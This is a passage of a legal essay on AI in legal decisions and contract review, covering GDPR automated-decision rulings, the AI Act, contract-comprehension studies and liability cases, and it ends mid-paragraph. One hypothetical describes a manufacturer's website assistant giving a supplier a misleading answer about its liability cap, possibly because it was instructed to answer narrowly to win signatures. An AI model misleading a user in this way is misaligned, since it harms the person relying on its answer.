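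The provider judges whether its system qualifies for the exemption. Systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their finances or reliability, never qualify. The way humans use a system can help to show that its task is limited, but the Commission states that a provider can't obtain the exemption just by requiring human involvement. A system that produces a specific recommendation on the case is not merely preparatory. This rules out most tools that would give a court an answer of "satisfied" or "not satisfied".

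Whether software counts as high-risk can also depend on whether it is used before or after the judge drafts the decision. Software that reads the case file and drafts a judgment for the judge is high-risk. The Commission would exempt software that compares the judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft leaves unanswered, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers. This distinction fits the research on anchoring, because the judge in the second case has already formed a view. A judge who gets an empty list from the exempt software may still assume that nothing is missing.

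### When a human relies on a score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person still has the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

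The Court of Justice has made it harder to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" at the end. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal how it weighted the data. It argued that lenders made the decisions and that it only supplied information.

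In December 2023, the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that lenders refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was low enough. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA had, and SCHUFA would not have to give it.

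Like a score, a legal recommendation may itself be an automated decision, for example when a separate company assesses insurance claims and the insurer almost always follows its recommendations. The ruling applies less clearly when the insurer runs the tool itself, because one organisation is then responsible for both the recommendation and the decision, leaving no gap in responsibility to close. In that case, the question is whether the employee who approved the recommendation contributed anything to the decision.

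Approval rates alone can't answer it. Suppose a tool is right on 95% of claims, and a careful reviewer accepts 99% of its correct recommendations and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. She will approve

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 96%

of what it recommends. If the tool is right 99% of the time, she will approve about 98%. A colleague who never opens a file approves 100%, which looks much the same. Courts could learn more from how long reviewers spent on each file, what they opened and whether they caught errors that the insurer had planted as a test.

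Regulators have found it easier to act when they find no human involvement at all. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a 2026 decision about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, which cut off their income from the company. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaints from 171 drivers, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions*. Uber has appealed. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters its policies include human reviews.

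An earlier case dealt with weak review more directly. Uber argued that its staff had looked at the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the company had not shown that this was much more than symbolic.

### The right to an explanation

People can't effectively contest an automated decision without knowing how it was made. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because her credit was too weak according to an automated assessment.

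The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might help to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

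A language model's recommendation is harder to explain in this way. A model can write fluent reasons for refusing a claim, but those reasons may not describe how it arrived at the refusal. An insurer could instead run the model again with one fact changed, such as the date the customer reported the accident, and see whether the recommendation changes. The insurer would have to do this several times, because the model can give different answers to the same question.

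The GDPR right to an explanation is firmest when a decision is automated under Article 22, so an organisation with real human reviewers may have to explain much less. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even if a human carefully reviewed the decision. It covers most listed high-risk systems and applies when a deployer bases a decision on a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 does not give anyone a right to have the decision changed.

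In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Regulators have generally read "necessary" more narrowly, so the change would make automation easier for companies to justify.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, seemed unconvinced at first. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026), and final negotiations come next. The existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

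### Britain's test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *SCHUFA* came after Brexit, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the reform as a move from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, 2026). Organisations can now automate many significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information, such as health data. Ministers can also define by regulation what counts as meaningful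 human involvement in particular cases.

The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026) sets out what a human reviewer should do. She should review the decision while she can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, and have the authority to change it. She should be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and should take the relevant data into account. The organisation should keep a record of her involvement. The list doesn't include having enough time, though a reviewer with forty seconds can hardly consider the relevant data.

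A human must review the decision before the organisation applies it. An appeal to a human afterwards is one of the safeguards for automated decisions, but it doesn't make the original decision a human one. Spot checks aren't enough either, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The English rule on delegated litigation is less strict about sampling, since a lawyer can sometimes supervise routine work by checking a sample.

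Organisations can easily misjudge their own review. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) describes ICO recruitment research that found many employers using automated tools were probably making solely automated decisions. Several did not realise this or did not acknowledge it. In August, the law firm expected final guidance that summer and a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, in 2027. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the regulator's products on automated decisions as forthcoming.

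### Three tools compared

The same kind of software can produce very different rights depending on who uses it and whom the decision concerns.

| Tool | High-risk under the AI Act? | Automated decision under data protection law? | Who gains a right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law firm's contract reviewer | No | No | Nobody |
| A court's case checker | Yes, if it recommends findings | Only if the human review is a formality | The debtor |
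| An insurer's claims tool | Apparently not | Yes, if the human review is a formality | An individual claimant, but not a company |

Suppose the freezer company and its lawyer are in the Netherlands. No entry in Annex III covers the review of commercial supply contracts, so the vendor has no duty under Article 14 to design the tool for oversight. The GDPR doesn't help either, because it protects individuals and clause 14 limits a company's liability. If the director ran the business as a sole trader, he would have data protection rights, but Article 22 would still fit poorly, since the tool advises him on a decision he makes himself. He would have a much stronger case if the customer had refused to deal with him because of an automated credit score. The law firm can still negotiate with its vendor for error rates, clear instructions and a record of what the tool read.

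Under the AI Act, the court will have to tell debtors that it uses the case checker, and they can ask for an explanation. Few may do so, since someone who ignores a lawsuit, as most debtors in Los Angeles do, is unlikely to ask how software contributed to the judgment. The Act's duties on the provider and the court matter more, because they protect people who never complain. A debtor could also rely on Article 22 of the GDPR if the staff and the judge approved everything without reading it, but the court might answer that national law authorises the process.

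The insurer's tool for settling car claims appears to be outside the high-risk class, because for insurance Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. Suppose the tool recommends refusing a motorist's €6,000 claim because he reported the accident late, and an employee approves the refusal in forty seconds. The refusal still affects the motorist's rights under his policy, and the employee hardly reviewed it. The motorist can argue that the decision was solely automated, ask for an explanation and demand that a human reconsider it. In the UK, the ICO's draft lists denial of insurance among the effects that can make a decision significant.

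If the employee had read the policy and the file, checked the dates and been authorised to pay, the motorist would have lost those special rights, but he would have had a better review and could still have sued on the policy. But the insurer decides whether its own review was meaningful, and the motorist can't see how long the employee spent on it. If the insurer wrongly believes the review was meaningful, it won't tell him that he has anything to contest.

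He may get another chance if he takes the refusal to a consumer dispute body. The Commission's draft guidelines describe 2025 amendments to EU law that require these bodies to tell the parties when they use automated means to decide a dispute, and that allow the parties to ask for a human to review the outcome.

If the freezer company had recall insurance and its insurer refused a claim on an AI tool's recommendation, the company couldn't use Article 22, however brief the human review had been. It could still sue on the policy, as it could before insurers used AI.

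## What a signer can understand and check

Neither the AI Act nor data protection law helps the freezer company's director with Schedule 3. If he has no lawyer, he has to find the problem himself, and his signature will generally bind the company whether or not he has read what he signs.

### Not reading and not understanding

Most people don't read the contracts they accept online. *Demo* (2025), which describes an AI tool for questioning terms of service, cites earlier research in which 86% of people spent less than a minute on terms that contained deliberately unreasonable clauses, and 93% accepted them. It also cites an estimate that Americans would need 201 hours a year to read all the policies they come across.

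People can also misunderstand a contract they have read, and this problem needs different remedies from not reading. A shorter contract may persuade more people to read it, but highlighting a clause doesn't help someone who reads the clause and misunderstands it. It is also harder to justify binding people to terms they read carefully and still couldn't understand than binding someone who made a reasonable choice to skip forty pages of terms for a free app.

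Researchers have often measured failure to read and failure to understand together. In one study, people received a 28-page bank agreement and read it as they normally would. Fewer than 5% remembered that it mentioned arbitration, but the result doesn't show how many had skipped that part and how many had read it without taking it in. Schwarcz, Cude and colleagues (2026), who describe that study in *Read but Not Understood?*, tried to isolate understanding by giving people only the relevant passage.

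The researchers surveyed about 2,500 American homeowners and analysed 2,440 responses. Each person read about several losses, such as a fire or a collapsed deck, and judged whether home insurance would cover them. One group answered from general knowledge of a typical policy. The other saw the relevant passage from the most common American policy next to each question and was told to assume that nothing else in the policy would prevent cover. People answered on a five-point scale from "definitely not covered" to "definitely covered". Either of the two points on the correct side counted as right, so someone who picked a point at random would be right 40% of the time.

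| Loss | Covered? | Right without policy text | Right with it | Confident without it | Confident with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake damages the house | No | 39% | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| Earthquake starts a fire | Yes | 62% | 37% | 46% | 55% |
| Customer of a home business slips on the path | No | 48% | 64% | 36% | 46% |
| Friend slips on the path at a small party | Yes | 52% | 66% | 39% | 46% |
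| Deck collapses from hidden termite damage | No | 39% | 20% | 32% | 57% |
| Deck collapses from termites the owner knew about | No | 59% | 60% | 38% | 60% |
| Switch that had been sparking causes a fire | Yes | 53% | 21% | 40% | 41% |

The policy text made people more accurate in three cases and less accurate in three, and it made no real difference in one. Even in the best case, more than a quarter of those who read it got the answer wrong.

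The two earthquake questions came with the same passage, so its length and vocabulary can't explain why it helped with one and hurt with the other. The passage excludes losses caused by earth movement, then in its last line restores cover for a resulting fire. Readers who stopped at the exclusion would answer correctly about the shaken house but not about the fire. For the sparking switch, the policy excludes losses from "neglect" but defines neglect as failing to protect the property during or after the loss. An owner who ignored the sparks beforehand is still covered, but a reader who relied on the everyday meaning of "neglect" would think he wasn't.

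Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that people read until they think they have the answer, then either stop or pay less attention. Their data can't show which of the two happens. They made the same mistake with the first deck case. The group, which includes two law professors who study insurance, had classed the loss as covered because the policy covers collapse from hidden insect damage. Several AI models, including OpenAI's o3, identified a later clause that covers deck damage only if it results directly from a building's collapse.

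The freezer contract has a similar structure. Clause 14 states how much the director's company could owe, but an exception in Schedule 3 overrides it. The homeowners missed exceptions in a few hundred words of text that they knew to be relevant, while the director's exception is forty pages later, under the heading "Quality and returns". Schwarcz and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to contracts without this back-and-forth structure, but that gives little reason to expect the director to do better than the homeowners, since his contract has a similar one.

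The signer's business experience may not help much either. Respondents whom the researchers classed as sophisticated about insurance were no more accurate than the others in six of the seven cases. This is some reason to doubt the common assumption that business people can protect their own interests when they read contracts, although the respondents were homeowners reading home insurance terms.

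Reading the policy made people more confident in six of the seven cases, including two where it made them less accurate. In the first deck case, the share who were right fell by about half, while the share who felt confident rose from 32% to 57%. Within each group, confident people were usually more accurate than unconfident ones, so the director's confidence is some evidence that he is right. But the extra confidence he gains by reading clause 14 is poor evidence that he has understood the contract.

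### What simplification loses

An AI tool can rewrite a contract in plain language, which should help with both problems. *How Smart Are Smart Readers?* (Arbel, 2024) tested this on consumer contracts from companies such as Netflix, Google and Spotify. On average, the models cut the contracts to about 30% of their original length and the estimated reading time from almost 21 minutes to about six. The best model, an early version of Claude, simplified the text enough for an 11-year-old to read. Others did much worse, and some made the language harder.

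Arbel then compared individual clauses with versions simplified by GPT-4. Most kept the main point, but several lost a qualification or a consequence:

- Netflix's terms made payments non-refundable to the extent that the law permits. The simplified version told customers that Netflix could not refund them, which is wrong wherever the law requires a refund.
- The *Wall Street Journal*'s arbitration clause preserved the customer's right to complain to government agencies. GPT-4 left that out.
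- Amazon's clause on the risk of loss became a statement that goods "are yours once we give them to the carrier". A customer might welcome that without realising that she bears the loss if the parcel disappears.
- Spotify capped its liability at the larger of $30 and what the user had paid in the previous twelve months, much like clause 14. GPT-4 replaced some of the legal terms with inexact everyday phrases, which changed the meaning.

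These models are now several generations old. Arbel expected some of their faults to be temporary, such as those caused by splitting long contracts into pieces, and current models can usually read a sixty-page contract whole. But any summary that removes 70% of the words has to leave something out, and exceptions are easy to lose because they often apply only in unusual circumstances. If the summary omits the recall exception, a director who reads only the summary won't know the exception exists.

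People can misunderstand plain language even when it leaves nothing out. In a 1994 study that Schwarcz and colleagues describe, people answered questions about excerpts from mortgages, loans and leases. The best performers answered about half correctly with the original wording and two-thirds with a simplified version.

### Easier reading without better understanding

*TermSight* (Huang, August and Sundaram, 2025) presents a reading tool for terms of service that keeps the original contract on the screen and adds explanations beside it. GPT-4o divides the contract into short passages and summarises each in at most twelve words. The tool marks passages red if they favour the company, green if they favour the user and yellow if they are neutral, and it uses stronger colours for passages relevant to that user. Clicking on a summary takes the reader to the original words. The tool also defines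 difficult phrases and gives an imagined example of how they might affect the user.

Twenty people each had ten minutes to read the terms of one online service with TermSight and ten minutes to read another's in an ordinary web layout with a table of contents. All but one preferred TermSight, and they rated it better on all seven measures, including how easy the terms were to read and how well they felt they understood them. But on six questions about the terms, they averaged 2.00 correct answers with TermSight and 2.15 without it. They remembered slightly more facts with TermSight, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

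Twenty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and ten minutes is short for more than a dozen policies. The researchers' explanation is that there was too much to take in. TermSight divided one service's terms into 759 passages and marked 172 as relevant to the reader, which was still far too many. Only six passages contained the answers to the test.

People who used the judgment-reading tool built by Chen and colleagues also felt that they understood more, but their scores did not reliably improve. A signer therefore has reason to test his understanding on a specific question, such as who would pay for a recall, before trusting his feeling that the contract now makes sense.

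Some TermSight users also stopped checking once they trusted the tool. One first compared the summaries with the original text and, when they seemed accurate, relied on them for the rest of the session. The summaries probably deserved some trust, since the researchers sampled 116 passages and found only five that the tool had labelled imperfectly. But a few accurate summaries at the start of a contract are weak evidence that the tool will correctly summarize an exception at the end.

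### Predicting a contract and advising on it

Models can be much better than people at predicting what a contract contains. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid one term in each of three real contracts and described a dispute that the term would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four answers.

One was a supply contract between a bottle manufacturer and a tea company. In the dispute, the tea company forecasts that it will need 110,000 extra bottles and the manufacturer makes them, but the tea company refuses to take them. The hidden term let the manufacturer charge for stock it had produced because of a forecast. Many lawyers wrongly answered that the tea company owed money only for signed purchase orders, which is a sensible guess and probably the usual arrangement.

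On the three contracts, 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time and 48 lawyers and judges were right 59% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Six AI models averaged 88%. On another 119 commercial contracts, mostly from 2026, the models were right 87% of the time.

This is impressive, but predicting a term doesn't tell a signer whether to accept it. A model might correctly predict that a large manufacturer's contract makes its suppliers pay for recalls. The director needs to know whether his company could survive paying for a recall, what insurance would cost and whether the order is worth the risk. He also has the contract, and a prediction of its terms is no substitute for reading them.

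The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden term matched the usual market or legal position, but only 59.8% of the time when it departed from that position. These rates imply that unusual terms made up about 18% of the sample but caused nearly 60% of the errors. An AI model classified the terms as usual or unusual, so the figures are approximate, but the pattern is bad for signers, who most need to hear about terms they wouldn't expect. Accuracy was also only 61% for indemnities, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses, compared with 98% for promissory notes.

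Asking several models would not have solved this. All six models missed the same five contracts, each of which contained a term that reversed the normal rule. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.54, higher than the 0.40 in Legal Research Bench.

A model reading the complete contract has an easier task because nobody has hidden the term. It could still substitute its expectations for the text, as people do. The director can use those expectations by asking a model, before he uploads the contract, what a supply agreement for electronic parts normally provides about liability for recalls. He can then ask for each difference between that answer and his own contract, with the wording. These differences are a good place to start reading, though they aren't necessarily bad terms.

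### Why AI advice sounds right

People without legal training seem to find AI legal advice at least as convincing as a lawyer's. TechRound describes three experiments on traffic, planning and property law problems that Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues published in 2025. In the first two, people who did not know who had written the advice said they were more willing to follow ChatGPT's than a lawyer's. In the third, participants tried to tell the two apart and were correct about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

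The experiments measured only what people said they would do. A preference for ChatGPT's advice does no harm if the advice is good, but the possible reasons for the preference are more worrying. ChatGPT used fewer words and sounded more decisive, while the lawyers added detail and avoided bold claims. Some of that caution may just protect the lawyer, but some of it shows the client where the answer could change. For example, a director may find "The cap looks normal, but I would need to see the schedules" much more useful than "accept this clause", even if it is less satisfying.

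The Reddit posts examined in *Credible, Not Always Correct* give a rough idea of what happens outside experiments. Most of the 153 accounts didn't mention any verification. The researchers argue that people acted on the advice because it read like a lawyer's and reassured them. The posts don't fully support that explanation, since someone may check an answer without mentioning it when posting. People who post about using AI may also differ from those who use it but don't post about it.

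Their point about responsibility is stronger. When laypeople take advice from a chatbot instead of a lawyer, they become responsible for checking it, even though they know the least law and will bear the loss if it is wrong. Reddit users sometimes found errors in AI answers and challenged overconfident ones, but they had no duty to the person who posted.

### Who supplies the assistant

So far the director has chosen his own tool. Suppose instead that the freezer manufacturer puts an AI assistant on the website where its suppliers sign contracts. The director asks it for the most his company could owe. It answers that clause 14 limits liability to twelve months' payments, which is badly misleading even though it quotes the clause accurately.

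This can happen without the manufacturer intending it. The manufacturer decides which documents the assistant searches, what instructions it follows and how to judge its success. If it measures success by completed signatures, it has little reason to pay for a tool that raises problems the signer hasn't asked about. The director can't see any of those choices, and so can't tell whether the assistant missed Schedule 3 or was told to answer questions narrowly.

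Company-written summaries already raise this problem. Before they built TermSight, Huang and colleagues watched another 20 people read the terms of large online services. Three of them opened a policy that began with the company's summary, and all three found that the summary left out important details. One noticed that it didn't mention the company's right to close an account for no reason. Three readers is a very small sample, but their experience is plausible.

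Headings can mislead in the same way. One participant skipped a section called "Content", then discovered that it dealt with rights over whatever users post. Reddit's terms state that headings are only for reference and don't affect the contract's interpretation. "Quality and returns" may be a fair label for most of Schedule 3, but it doesn't show that the schedule also removes the cap.

A tool that the signer chooses has no such bias toward the other side, but it still reads a document the other side wrote. Arbel warns that companies might draft contracts in ways that defeat AI readers. For example, the freezer manufacturer could write the recall exception without mentioning clause 14 or using the word "liability", which would make it harder to find by searching.

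Someone with no stake in the deal could supply the assistant instead. *Pair-a-Legal* (2026), a Singapore government project that was in testing in January, is meant to help the public understand contracts such as leases, employment agreements and insurance policies. Public funding removes the conflict of interest, but it is still difficult to find one exception in sixty pages.

One advantage of asking the manufacturer is that its lawyers know where the exceptions are. The director can write to his contact there and ask, "Does anything in the contract make us liable for more than the cap in clause 14?" A person who has to answer that question by email is less likely to overlook Schedule 3 than an assistant that answers whatever suppliers ask. The director should keep the reply, but he should still read the contract.

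### What a signer can do without a lawyer

The director should give his tool every schedule and attachment and ask for the clause behind each claim. Some developers build this requirement into their software. In the system described in *Terminators* (2025), one AI agent must give the source of every term it extracts from a contract, and a second agent checks the term against that source. The director can do this check himself for the few claims that matter most. He should read each clause to its last line and look up any capitalised word in the definitions, because the homeowners made their mistakes on those parts.

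Asking for the supporting clause is also useful when the tool can't provide one. The tool can cite a clause for "Liability is capped at twelve months' payments" but not for "Nothing else affects the cap", so the director knows that he needs to look for exceptions himself. Searching the document for "except", "unless", "subject to" and "notwithstanding" takes a few minutes and will turn up many of them.

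He should then ask what would make the advice wrong. If he asks "What in this contract could make us pay more than $300,000?" rather than "Is this cap acceptable?", he prompts the tool to search the schedules instead of comparing clause 14 with other caps. The choice of question matters because chatbot users must do much of the thinking themselves. When Chen and colleagues let their readers use DeepSeek, a general chatbot, alongside a judgment, it helped with questions the readers had already worked out, but they still had to think of the questions and check the sources.

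The director knows how his business loses money, so he could describe a possible loss to the tool in detail. For example, a bad capacitor might get into a batch of boards, leading the customer to recall 4,000 freezers at $500 each. He could then ask who would pay the $2 million and under which provisions. An answer such as "your company pays $300,000, under clause 14" at least gives him something to test. He can ask where the contract deals with recalls and read that part. He can also ask which facts would change the answer, such as whether the customer had specified the faulty capacitor, and check those facts against his own records.

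In the TermSight study, 12 of the 20 participants said that imagined scenarios like this one made the consequences of a phrase clearer. But when the researchers checked 113 scenarios, they found one that misstated the contract. Under the terms, users don't gain ownership of material they download, whereas in the scenario they might lose ownership of their own work by uploading it. So the director also needs to check the answer to his recall question against the contract.

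These checks can't tell him whether he has understood what he found, and at some point he should pay for a lawyer. The rule for deciding whether a check is worth its cost gives a rough threshold. In the earlier example, a full reading cost $1,200, would catch 80% of the provisions that defeat the cap, and such a provision would lose the company $100,000 on average. The reading is worth buying if the chance that he has missed one is more than

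1,200 / (0.8 × 100,000) = 1.5%.

More than a quarter of the homeowners who read the policy text misjudged even the easiest of the seven cases, so the signer can hardly be 98.5% sure of his own reading of sixty pages. By the same calculation, an AI tool and ten minutes of reading are enough for a gym membership that could cost him at most $480. A lawyer who charged $300 and would catch 80% of the problems would be worth hiring only if the signer thought it at least about 78% likely that he had missed something that would cost him the full amount.

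However good the tool seems, a signer should see a lawyer if the result depends on law outside the contract, as with Netflix's refunds "to the extent permitted" by law. The same applies if the tool changes its conclusion when the signer rephrases the question, or if the signer can't explain the clause in his own words. A loss that would close the company is reason enough by itself, because an average doesn't show how bad the worst case is.

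He will also get more from the lawyer if he has already found the recall exception and asks her about it. She may then need only twenty minutes to explain what it does and suggest new wording. If he sends her only clause 14 and asks whether the cap is normal, she may well give him the same answer as the tool.

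## What a signature binds and what remedies remain

If the director signs without noticing the recall exception, Schedule 3 still binds his company. He can escape it in only a few situations. Most of them depend on what the freezer manufacturer said or knew, and what his own AI tool told him hardly matters.

### Bound without reading

The leading English case is *L'Estrange v F Graucob* (1934). Harriet L'Estrange, who ran a café, bought a cigarette vending machine and signed the seller's order form without reading it. The machine jammed within days. A clause in small print excluded every warranty not stated on the form, and the judges held her to it because she had signed. They would have made an exception for fraud or misrepresentation. One of them, Lord Justice Maugham, said he regretted the result.

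American courts call their version of the rule the duty to read. Blasie (2024), in *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable*, explains that a court asks whether the other party could reasonably take the signature as agreement, whatever the signer had in mind. A signer who ignores the duty can't be sued for it but is bound by the terms. Not consulting a lawyer is no excuse, and neither is being unable to read the language. In a 2008 Pennsylvania case that Blasie cites, a man at a junkyard signed a release he couldn't read, and the court said he could have asked someone bilingual to translate it.

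The rule exists mainly because the other side relies on the signature. The freezer manufacturer will plan production around the contract and may turn away other suppliers, and it can't tell whether the director read all sixty pages. Excusing people who didn't read a contract would also give anyone who regretted signing one a reason to lie about having read it.

Blasie objects that the rule presumes a reader who could have understood the terms. Schwarcz and colleagues found that their respondents often misjudged what a typical home insurance policy covers. They call it arguably illogical to treat people as agreeing to contracts that most of them can't understand. Some companies also try to keep customers from reading their terms. According to Blasie, when AT&T added an arbitration clause, it tested the envelope, the cover letter and the contract to make sure that customers would not read it.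 A company that does this has little basis for claiming that it relied on the signature.

Blasie wants a statute requiring standard consumer contracts to be understandable to the average intended customer. It would not protect the freezer company, which isn't a consumer and can hire a lawyer. AI may weaken even a consumer's objection that a contract was too hard to understand, because a judge could reply that anyone can now get a contract explained for a few dollars. That reply would be fair only if the explanations were reliable on unusual terms, where the models Arbel and Hoffman tested did worst.

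### Whose mistake it was

Suppose the director's own tool told him the cap covered everything. The manufacturer said nothing false and didn't know about the tool, so the director's company bears the consequences of his mistake. A court would treat bad advice from his lawyer or a relative the same way.

The result can change if the misleading answer came from the manufacturer. In *Curtis v Chemical Cleaning*, a 1951 English case, a customer took a wedding dress to be cleaned and asked why she had to sign a form. The assistant told her the shop did not accept liability for damage to beads and sequins. The form actually excluded liability for all damage, and the dress came back stained. The Court of Appeal refused to let the cleaners rely on the wider exclusion, even though the assistant had not meant to deceive her.

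This fits the assistant on the manufacturer's website, which quoted clause 14 accurately but gave the director a false answer about the most his company could owe. If a court followed *Curtis*, the manufacturer could not rely on Schedule 3, and a $2 million recall would cost the director's company $300,000. The other usual remedies are damages and cancelling the whole contract, though cancelling is difficult once the boards are inside the customer's freezers.

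The manufacturer can't easily blame the software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, while another page of the website correctly stated that he couldn't. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. Other courts don't have to follow the tribunal, but its reasoning is sound, since the airline chose to use a chatbot to answer customers' questions.

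A business signer faces more obstacles than a passenger. Many American courts consider it unreasonable to rely on a statement that the written contract contradicts, and the director had the contract. The manufacturer's terms may also state that neither side relied on anything outside the document. English courts enforce such a clause between businesses if the clause is reasonable. The director also has to prove what the assistant told him, so he should save the conversation before he signs.

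### Other ways out

A signer's mistake about the terms normally helps him only if the other side knew of it or should have. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted per pound a price they had meant to charge per piece, which would have cut the price to about a third. The buyers must have realised the mistake, so the court refused to hold the sellers to the offer. The manufacturer has no reason to suspect that the director misread Schedule 3. The director would have a much better case if he had emailed, "We are signing on the basis that our liability for recalls stops at $300,000," and the manufacturer had signed without correcting him.

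American courts can also excuse one side's mistake when enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, but usually not if that side accepted the risk of being mistaken. A director who signs knowing he hasn't read the schedules has probably accepted that risk.

The plea that a document was not what the signer thought is called *non est factum*, "it is not my deed". The leading English case, *Saunders v Anglia Building Society*, concerned a 78-year-old widow who had broken her glasses. She thought she was signing a gift of her house to her nephew, but the document transferred it to his associate, who mortgaged it. The House of Lords still ruled for the lender in 1970. The plea requires that the signer took reasonable care and that the document was fundamentally different from the one the signer had in mind, whereas the director knew he was signing a supply contract.

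Under the doctrine of unconscionability, American courts can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term, typically when the party bound by it also had little real choice. Take-it-or-leave-it terms from a much larger customer help show that lack of choice. But a term that makes the supplier of defective boards pay for the recall is harsh but not grossly unfair, and courts seldom release businesses from their contracts on this ground. The English doctrine is narrower and requires exploitation of someone at a serious disadvantage.

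A rule in the German Civil Code fits Schedule 3 better. It keeps a standard term out of the contract if the term is so unusual that the other party need not expect it, and the document's appearance can help make a term unusual. Businesses can use the rule too. An exception that removes a liability cap but appears under the heading "Quality and returns" is arguably an example. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Contracts* has a similar rule for when the drafter had reason to believe the signer would have refused if he had known about the term, but few courts apply it to deals between companies.

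The director's lawyer may do better to argue about what the exception covers. Courts often read ambiguous wording against whoever drafted it, which Schwarcz and colleagues describe as the primary rule of insurance law. The words "clause 14 shall not apply to Recall Costs" are clear enough, but if the contract doesn't define Recall Costs, the lawyer can argue that they include collecting and repairing the freezers and exclude the manufacturer's lost sales. On a $2 million claim, that narrower reading could be worth more than any of the defences.

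### Extra protection for consumers

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 makes a term unenforceable against a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it significantly unbalances the contract against them. The rest of the contract stands. EU law has a similar rule. The main subject of the contract and the price are generally exempt from this test if the terms are clear, so a consumer usually can't use it to challenge a price for being too high.

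Businesses get less protection. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets English courts strike down some unreasonable standard terms between companies, mainly those in which a company limits its own liability. Schedule 3 instead increases what the other side owes, so the Act is unlikely to help.

Consumers can sometimes cancel without giving a reason. In the UK and the EU, they normally have 14 days to withdraw from a contract made online or by phone, with exceptions such as made-to-order goods. A US federal rule gives buyers three business days to cancel many sales made at their homes. A review can therefore still help after signing. Someone who joins a gym online in Leeds can show the contract to an adviser on the tenth day and still cancel. The freezer company has no such period unless the director negotiates one.

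### Who pays for wrong advice

A client who loses money because a lawyer was careless can sue the lawyer, and in England the lawyer's insurance will usually pay. A director who relied on a chatbot has a much weaker claim against its provider, partly because of the terms he accepted when he opened the account.

OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 told users not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice. They also limited OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. For someone paying $20 a month, that is $240. The freezer company's director would have accepted this kind of limit on his adviser's liability for misreading the twelve-month cap on his company's liability, although the lost protection was worth $1.7 million.

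Courts may refuse to enforce these limits against a consumer if they are unfair, and a provider takes a legal risk if it advertises a product as equal to a lawyer but disclaims this in the small print. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against DoNotPay, which had sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's. Under a settlement finalised in 2025, the company agreed to pay $193,000 and is barred from making such claims without evidence. But a regulator's settlement rarely covers what an individual customer lost on a contract.

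New European rules on defective products won't compensate a company that signed a bad contract either. They cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate only individuals, for injury, damaged property and destroyed data.

Clients are in a better position if the AI product is itself a law firm. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports on a firm that the Solicitors Regulation Authority approved in 2025. Its clients can complain about a regulated business that has the insurance the regulator requires, no matter how much of the work software does.

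### Chatbots and unlicensed practice

US states forbid practising law without a licence, and an insurer is now trying to use that rule against OpenAI. The dispute behind *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* began in January 2024, when Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon Life's American insurance company and signed a release giving up any further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen her case, and her lawyer reminded her of the release.

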